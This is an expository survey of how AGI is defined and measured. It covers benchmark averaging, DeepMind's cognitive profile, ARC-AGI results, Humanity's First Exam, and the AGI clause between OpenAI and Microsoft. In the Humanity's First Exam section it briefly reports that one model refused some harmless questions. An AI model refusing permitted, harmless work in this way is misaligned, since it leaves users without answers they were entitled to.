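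### How an average can hide a missing ability

A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. A system that scores 90 in every domain has a mean of 90 by either method.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses that nothing can really make up for. In people, for example, a poor working memory limits reasoning. Fourati proposes a family of averages that includes both kinds of mean:

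M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 on this measure, and GPT-5 drops from 58 to 24. (Fourati used a total for GPT-5 that was one point higher than the current one.)

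If any score is zero, M(p) is also zero whenever p is zero or negative. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with about a millionth of full marks. This choice greatly affects the geometric mean. The system with nine perfect scores gets 25 with Fourati's minimum, but 63 with a minimum of 1 percent. GPT-5's geometric mean, which Fourati gives as 16, would be about 39 with the 1 percent minimum. No memory test is precise enough to justify one minimum over the other.

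The combined score also ranks the system with nine perfect scores and one zero, which gets about 38, below a system that scores 40 in everything. The first system would be far more useful for most purposes.

Fourati also applied the stricter averages within each domain. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 percent to 19 percent because it had failed the card-sorting test, which is worth one point out of ten. GPT-5 had transcribed speech as well as people do, but its hearing score fell from 60 percent to almost zero because it had no points for speech sounds, rhythm or musical judgement. The hearing penalty makes little sense, since transcribing a meeting does not depend on musical ability.

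To support the stricter score of 24, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests do not mean the same thing.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten domains equally. A system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from those two domains, yet Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information can be generally intelligent.

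Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and warn that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total. Their definition of AGI avoids the averaging objection because it requires 100 percent, which a system can only reach with full marks in every domain. The objection does apply to lower scores, and so to the claim in the subtitle of Khoja and Hiscott's article that AI is "already halfway to AGI". A system could reach Khoja's threshold of 95 with only half marks for memory storage.

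### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have good evidence that CHC tests do this for people, but that evidence comes from how scores vary among people. A model might pass or fail the same test for a different reason than a person would.

GPT-4 got full marks for writing essays and none for a set of simple tasks with letters, such as counting the t's in "Tennessee", a combination that would be very strange in an adult. GPT-4 processes text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so its input does not directly show how a word is spelled. The zero reflects a real weakness, but not the poor reading it would suggest in a person.

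A pass can be just as misleading. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict well how people will do on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not be true of AI, so they gave reasoning no extra weight. Mitchell's worry about exams applies to their other tests too, unless skills that are correlated in people are also correlated in models.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a finding by Ilić and Gignac (2024) that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. This is some evidence that a model's skills depend on one another as a person's do, but it does not show that they do, because the correlation could also arise if larger models learn more of everything.

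Some of the tasks have no close human equivalent. For example, a model can generate an image directly, whereas a person has to imagine it and then draw it with a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues include image generation anyway, as an indirect measure of imagination.

Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in using a theory that is older than the debate about AGI, because a developer cannot drop a weak domain after seeing the results. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the AI versions of the tests and their weights much later, and the century of research on people does not validate those choices. Aguilera Briones also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

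Failures are therefore easier to interpret than passes. If a model cannot do something that almost every adult can, it has a gap in its abilities, whatever the cause. If it passes, a tester needs to try different versions of the task, and preferably some real-world work, to find out how far the ability extends.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue there that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their co-authors include Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, who both worked on *Levels of AGI*.

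They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is not on the list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately for each faculty.

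Their procedure has three stages. First, testers give the AI system a wide range of private tasks that an independent organisation has checked. Some should be easy for people but hard for AI. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma), a broader group than the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty.

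The result is a profile, with no overall score. A system might beat 95 percent of people at reasoning, 80 percent at perception and 12 percent at learning. An average would hide the learning score, which is the most useful number for anyone considering the system for a new job. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, and would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

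Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI. One possible standard is beating the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The real share must be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it would still be well below half. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no sample captures everything that people can do.

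A profile still requires averaging, because each faculty covers many skills that someone has to combine into one percentile. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events and remembering to do something later. A system that never remembered to do things later could still get a respectable score for memory. Burnell and colleagues mention simple averages and more advanced statistical models but do not choose between them.

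Burnell and colleagues differ most from Hendrycks and colleagues on tools. They would test the whole system, including anything built into it, because developers often do not disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, a distinction that comes from the human brain, and ask only how well the system keeps track of information over time. A product that writes itself notes would therefore get credit for them. But a history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can look up the answers. They would decide such cases test by test, and at a minimum they would give the people in the sample the same tools.

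Burnell and colleagues have not scored any real system, because many of the tests they need do not exist. The largest gaps are in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, to design new tests that would help fill these gaps. Researchers also have yet to show how well a score on each faculty predicts performance at real work. Until they do, Burnell and colleagues advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual job as well.

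## The ARC-AGI tests of learning new tasks

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for some faculties, including learning. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks intelligence consists of learning.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised. Otherwise a developer could get a high score in almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the system might still be useless at everything else.

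The fast and slow chess learners in Chen and colleagues' example end up equally skilled, but by this definition the faster one is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. For example, a judge who learns slowly but decides wisely also seems intelligent.

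Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

### Searching for tasks that only people find easy

Because no tester can check every skill, Chollet has also suggested judging that AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but not for the machine. A system that learned as efficiently as people would easily learn a new task that most people pick up in a few minutes, so struggling with one such task is enough to show that a system is not AGI.

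It is much harder to show that a system is AGI, because someone might later think of a task it cannot do. Shane Legg's version of the test sets a time limit on the search for such a task. After a system has passed a set of ordinary tests, a team spends months looking for something that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team finds nothing, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes.

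The result then depends on how good the team is at finding failures. A system that fails 1 in 100 everyday tasks has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 of them picked at random. A team that knows where AI systems tend to go wrong should find a failure much sooner. Legg's test also needs rules for what counts as a failure, since people make mistakes on easy tasks too.

### A grid puzzle and a game without instructions

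One puzzle in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, shows several pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second, only the black areas completely enclosed by green lines have turned yellow. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second one. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often requires several rules at once. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes in ARC-AGI-2.

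ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. In one, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which squares are guards or how to win. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. All the games use a 64 by 64 grid and at most seven kinds of action, and they avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 harder ones private.

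An AI system scores well if it needs few actions. For each level, the score is

S = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. A cap limits the extra credit for beating people. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

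Squaring the ratio can produce odd rankings. A system that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent, while one that matches people on the first four levels but never solves the last scores 67 percent. The formula also ignores thinking time, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

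The standard for "easy" is looser than Chollet's test suggests. The foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them finished every level. People can therefore solve all the games, but an ordinary person might well fail some. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above typical human performance.

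### From 3 percent to 100 percent

Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. The table combines figures from the foundation's launch paper, ARC Prize's results page, its reports on *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's (2026) account in *ARC Prize 2026*. The "provider adapter" lets a model use its developer's memory features.

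| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
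| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

(The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79 percent, in November.)

Smaller systems also improved. The foundation's yearly competition requires entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, and the 2026 winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 73 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 76 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available model. The system kept files of rules it had confirmed and guesses it had ruled out, and consulted them as it played.

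### Why one model got two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 software prompts a model for one move at a time. Before each move, the model does hidden reasoning and then writes a visible reply. The standard setup carries only the visible replies forward, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The provider adapter also carries the hidden reasoning forward, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

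OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters, so the model was in effect working out each game from scratch on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only about a sixth as much text.

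GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. Its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent reflects both a better model and the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the software, but similar memory features got GPT-5.6 Sol to just 38.3 percent, and on the easier public games, so GPT-6 Astra must be much better at playing them. Comparing its 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8 percent does exaggerate the improvement, because the setups differ. With the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

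Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores measure the model together with software, because some software always has to decide what the model sees on the next turn. The standard setup tests how well models do with the same minimal software, including how well they choose what to write down. The adapter shows what performance a customer could get from the product. The choice of setup can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard setup but lower with the adapter.

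When software is written for particular puzzles, some of the intelligence comes from the programmer. Before the launch, the foundation tried a setup that researchers at Duke University had built after seeing three of the games. On a version of one game they had not seen, the setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. The provider adapter is less open to this objection, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products.

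An average tester would not clearly beat GPT-6 Astra with either setup. OpenAI estimates that the average person scores 48 percent on the easy games. If that is about right, the model's lower score is above the average person's, even though the model got it on harder games.

### Why a full score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It argues that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that success on ARC-AGI is impressive but not proof of AGI, and expects the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

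This is consistent with Chollet's test. ARC-AGI-3 was one attempt to find tasks that people can learn and machines cannot, and a machine that passes it might still fail the next attempt. The games also test learning over a rather short time. A player has to remember the rules only until the game ends, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would check whether it still knew them two days later.

A specialized model can also score highly. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 after its developers trained it from scratch. That is more than ten times o3's score in 2025, although o3 could do far more things. Aguilera Briones worries more generally that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

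Prior practice is harder to rule out. The foundation suspects that leading models were trained on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the test had not mentioned. Chollet's definition requires the tester to account for practice, but only the developer knows what was in the training data. The foundation therefore made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful but does not measure how much a model had.

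The results should still count as some evidence of the ability to learn new tasks. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. Instead, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The foundation used this count to measure learning efficiency, and the model beat the baseline about six months after launch. But the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

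The next version may fit Chollet's test less well. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test the invention of new ideas. ARC Prize is also considering how to test AI systems that improve themselves. Most people have never invented anything of note or improved an AI system, and failing a task that ordinary people would also fail doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence as Chollet's test describes it. To fit that test, the new benchmark would need tasks that ordinary people can do.

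### Humanity's First Exam

Another way to look for gaps is to ask simple questions many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 544 questions that need no special knowledge. In one, the test-taker counts the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, the test-taker names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

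The questions come in 136 sets, each with an original and three close variants. The team wrote them between May and July 2026 and kept only questions that at least one of the models they were using had got wrong. Four people then tried each original without tools, and the team kept the set only if at least three of the four answered correctly.

Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The team also measured consistency by calculating how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

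About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. Longer reasoning helped the models a good deal with text but very little with pictures. OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3 could not have revealed this weakness, because the software describes each frame to the model as text.

The exam measures the models' reliability well, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people. On the questions included in the exam, individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the same questions repeatedly. If people's slips were random, someone with 90.8 percent accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21 percent of the time. Real people would probably do better, because some would find a given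 question easy every time.

The exam also resembles Legg's search. The team spent about three months looking for failures and found many, mostly in models that newer ones have since replaced. But Legg's test would require a new search for failures in the new model.

Even without one, a few failures remain. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random slips, its 97.8 percent accuracy on single tries means it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions, roughly 11 of the 544, that it gets wrong nearly every time. These are the best candidates for the tasks that Chollet and Legg have in mind. But the human testers tried only the original question in each set, so nobody knows whether people find all 11 easy.

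## OpenAI's definition by economic value and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Such work includes bookkeeping, which a model might do better than an accountant even if it miscounts coffee mugs. For nearly seven years, OpenAI also had an agreement with Microsoft under which valuable rights depended on whether AGI existed, so someone had to be able to decide whether it did.

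### The charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" can refer to how much a system could do alone or to how much its owner lets it do alone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a case between these in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI was using one of its models to improve the design of a chip called Jalapeño. About a month before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep looking for improvements instead of stopping to study the ones it had made. They relied on verification to confirm that the design was correct, and read the changes afterwards. People had chosen the goal and built the checks but had not approved each change.

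Brockman also told Stratechery that people must keep oversight and control of AI "forever". If OpenAI holds to that, its systems can meet the charter's definition only if "autonomous" refers to what they could do, regardless of what OpenAI lets them do.

The charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform. A tester could limit the comparison to people who do each job for a living, but would still have to choose between the typical worker and the best. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms people if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much, though many employers would think it does. Brockman has argued that customers really want to know "the price per task", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026).

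Read literally, the plural "systems" in OpenAI's definition would allow a collection of narrow programs, such as one for tax returns and another for driving, to count together as AGI. VentureBeat quotes a later version from OpenAI that rules out this reading by referring to "a highly autonomous system".

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the words "economically valuable" contain a value judgement. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Johnson argues that wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward all affect which work has economic value. Care and ethical judgement may count for little. This is a good reason not to treat the charter's definition as a measure of general intelligence. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know how AI will affect paid employment.

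OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits the charter's references to autonomy and work. A very intelligent system that needed instructions every few minutes might meet this definition but not the charter's.

### Most tasks, hours, wages or jobs

The word "most" needs a unit of measurement. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people work the same hours, each in one of three occupations. Each occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and an AI system outperforms the workers at some of the tasks.

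| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 20 | $90 | 9 of 10 |
| Accountant | 20 | $60 | 8 of 10 |
| Care worker | 60 | $20 | 2 of 10 |

The system is better at 19 of the 30 tasks, or 63 percent. Those tasks take up 46 percent of working hours, because most of the workers are care workers, but account for 67 percent of wages, because programmers and accountants are paid more. The system cannot take over any of the three jobs completely. It is therefore AGI if work is measured by tasks or wages, but not if it is measured by hours or whole jobs.

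The count of tasks also depends on how finely the tester divides the work. Splitting each care task into three would leave the system ahead on 23 of 50 tasks, fewer than half.

Using wages creates a different problem, because the system itself can change them. Suppose competition from the system lowers the pay of programmers and accountants to $20 an hour too. Its share of wages then falls from 67 to 46 percent, and it no longer counts as AGI even though it can do the same work. A tester could prevent this by using the jobs and wages of a fixed year, much as Genewein and colleagues limited their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010.

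The charter doesn't choose a unit. "Economically valuable" perhaps suggests wages, while a government worried about unemployment would care more about hours and jobs.

### From a board decision to a fixed date

OpenAI (2019) announced in July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than shifting its focus to building a product. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling these technologies. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the main announcements to trace how the companies described the limit on AGI from 2019 on.

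By 2023, OpenAI had said that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, VentureBeat reported. The exclusion fitted the charter's promise to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". But it also meant that OpenAI could limit Microsoft's rights by deciding that it had attained AGI, a term nobody had defined precisely.

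The companies agreed on a more concrete definition that year but did not publish it. In December 2024, the news site The Information described the terms, using documents OpenAI had given investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion. Under this condition, OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*.

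The profit test is easy to understand as a commercial term, since Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could pay the early investors in full, but it is a poor definition of AGI. A narrow program that designed extremely profitable drugs could pass. If three companies released equally capable general systems in the same month, competition might keep each one's profits below the threshold, even though any one of them would have passed alone. The test was also less objective than a dollar figure might seem, because it referred to profits the systems could generate, not profits already earned, so somebody would have had to judge a forecast.

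The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 brought in outside judges. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the declaration. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the outcome:

- Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in offering OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
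- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its access to OpenAI's models would last through 2032 even if AGI came earlier, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* explains.

A verdict of AGI would therefore have cost Microsoft less than before, because it would have kept the models themselves.

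On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that nothing in the announcements changed their relationship, the contractual definition of AGI, or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. The contract evidently contained a definition, but none of the announcements that Willison quotes includes it.

Two months later the companies removed the trigger. Under terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman later confirmed to reporters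 that no contractual trigger remained.

### Who gets to decide

Under the board's original power, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration would free its most valuable system from Microsoft's licence, and Microsoft had a reason to oppose one. A panel could reduce this conflict of interest, but only if neither company controlled it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a Verge article from October 2025, asked who would choose the experts. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* pointed out that outsiders did not know what criteria the experts would use. Unless the contract specified the criteria, an expert who shared Chollet's view of intelligence and one who followed the charter could have disagreed about whether the same model was AGI.

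The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could reject a premature claim, but it could not rule on a system that OpenAI chose not to call AGI.

Contracts often contain vague terms that courts can apply. A judge deciding whether someone took "reasonable care" can consult a long record of earlier decisions. The AGI panel would have had no such record, and might have met only once. Replacing the panel with dates gave the companies certainty, but the dates do not depend on what AI can do.

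With a lot of money at stake and good access to the evidence, the companies preferred not to depend on a judgment about whether AGI had been reached. This does not show that nobody can define AGI well enough for a contract. OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and certainty, and the April agreement also let it sell its products through any cloud provider, which may have mattered more to it than the AGI clause.

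At least one of OpenAI's other commitments still depends on a judgement about AGI. The charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone must therefore forecast the project's chance of success and judge its values, and the charter doesn't assign either task to anyone outside OpenAI.

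### The five-stage scale

OpenAI has also used an internal scale of progress. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions for a user, "innovators" that help with invention, and "organizations", meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The last stage is closest to the charter's definition.

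These stages describe kinds of system but set no pass marks, and AI need not go through them in order. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model had found the proof, which seems to fit the innovator stage. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, was still failing more than a quarter of a test of computer use, a skill from the earlier agent stage.

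### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the AGI trigger was dropped from its contract with Microsoft. In an interview recorded before the announcement, Brockman told Stratechery that the world was "in some ways" in the AGI era. Brockman did not commit to a particular model, but said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

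At the press briefing for the launch, Brockman went a little further, telling reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic). Information Age reports that Brockman predicted people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman thought it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI, but said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment Brockman had once expected. The briefing ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

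When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the news site The New Stack, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Greg Brockman said at a company event that he personally believed AGI had arrived. OpenAI made no formal declaration, though some coverage made his statement sound more official. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he had told journalists GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI, but also quoted him as saying "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". OpenAI's official account did not use the term, and its launch posts listed benchmark results, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has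 arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, comes to the same conclusion and adds that saying an "era" has begun is a historical claim, which is harder to disprove than a claim about a test. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have caused Microsoft to lose some of its rights, but in September it had no effect on the contract.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September, he posted "AGI has arrived" on X, congratulated OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre, who had called the company's site in Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web rightly says that these interests do not make the claim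 false. Still, they make it important to see the evidence, and Huang did not offer a definition of AGI to compare it with.

Huang had made an earlier announcement in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. Fridman's test was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). According to TechSpot, Huang thought that an AI could run such a company, but not Nvidia. On a later earnings call, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A claim limited to certain tasks leaves out the generality that distinguishes AGI from narrow AI.

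### Replies to the claims

The AGI Society's review, published on 10 September, found no direct results from Astra on some of the tests that researchers had proposed, which does not mean that Astra failed them. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

The Society also warned against combining the capabilities of different systems. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof is impressive evidence about OpenAI's technology, but not about whether Astra is AGI.

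Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". People can check this prediction, and such failures would be strong evidence that Astra is not AGI as Chollet and Legg understand it. They would be weak evidence that it falls short of the charter's definition, which requires only most economically valuable work, because nobody is paid to do many of the things an eight-year-old can do.

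Johnson also denied that Astra had achieved AGI, arguing that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But if so, the public evidence cannot show that Astra falls short of AGI either. Johnson's narrower point, that a high benchmark score does not by itself prove AGI, is more convincing. ARC Prize had said much the same about its own games.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes these remarks but disagrees with them. It accuses independent critics of changing their standards, and Marcus in particular of helping to write a definition based on an educated adult and then turning to ten much harder requirements from a bet. That complaint is reasonable, since almost no one could meet several of the ten. But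 it does not support Huang's claim, because Astra does not appear to have a score on the educated-adult definition either.

OpenAI's leaders have somewhat distanced themselves from the term. In April, chief executive Sam Altman published company principles that dealt less with a future AGI and more with the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Information Age reports that Altman has since called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Siegler thinks Brockman was using it as a marketing term, and blames OpenAI for much of the confusion about its meaning.

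Still, evidence that Astra outperforms people at work would support Brockman's view under the charter's definition. Brockman told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new". Bauschard explains that this matters for the definition because a model that can operate spreadsheets and websites can carry out work that earlier models could only give advice about. To show that Astra outperforms people at such work, OpenAI would need to compare the two on real jobs. It has a benchmark for this purpose, GDPval, but TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials for Astra.

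## Tests of how much paid work AI can do

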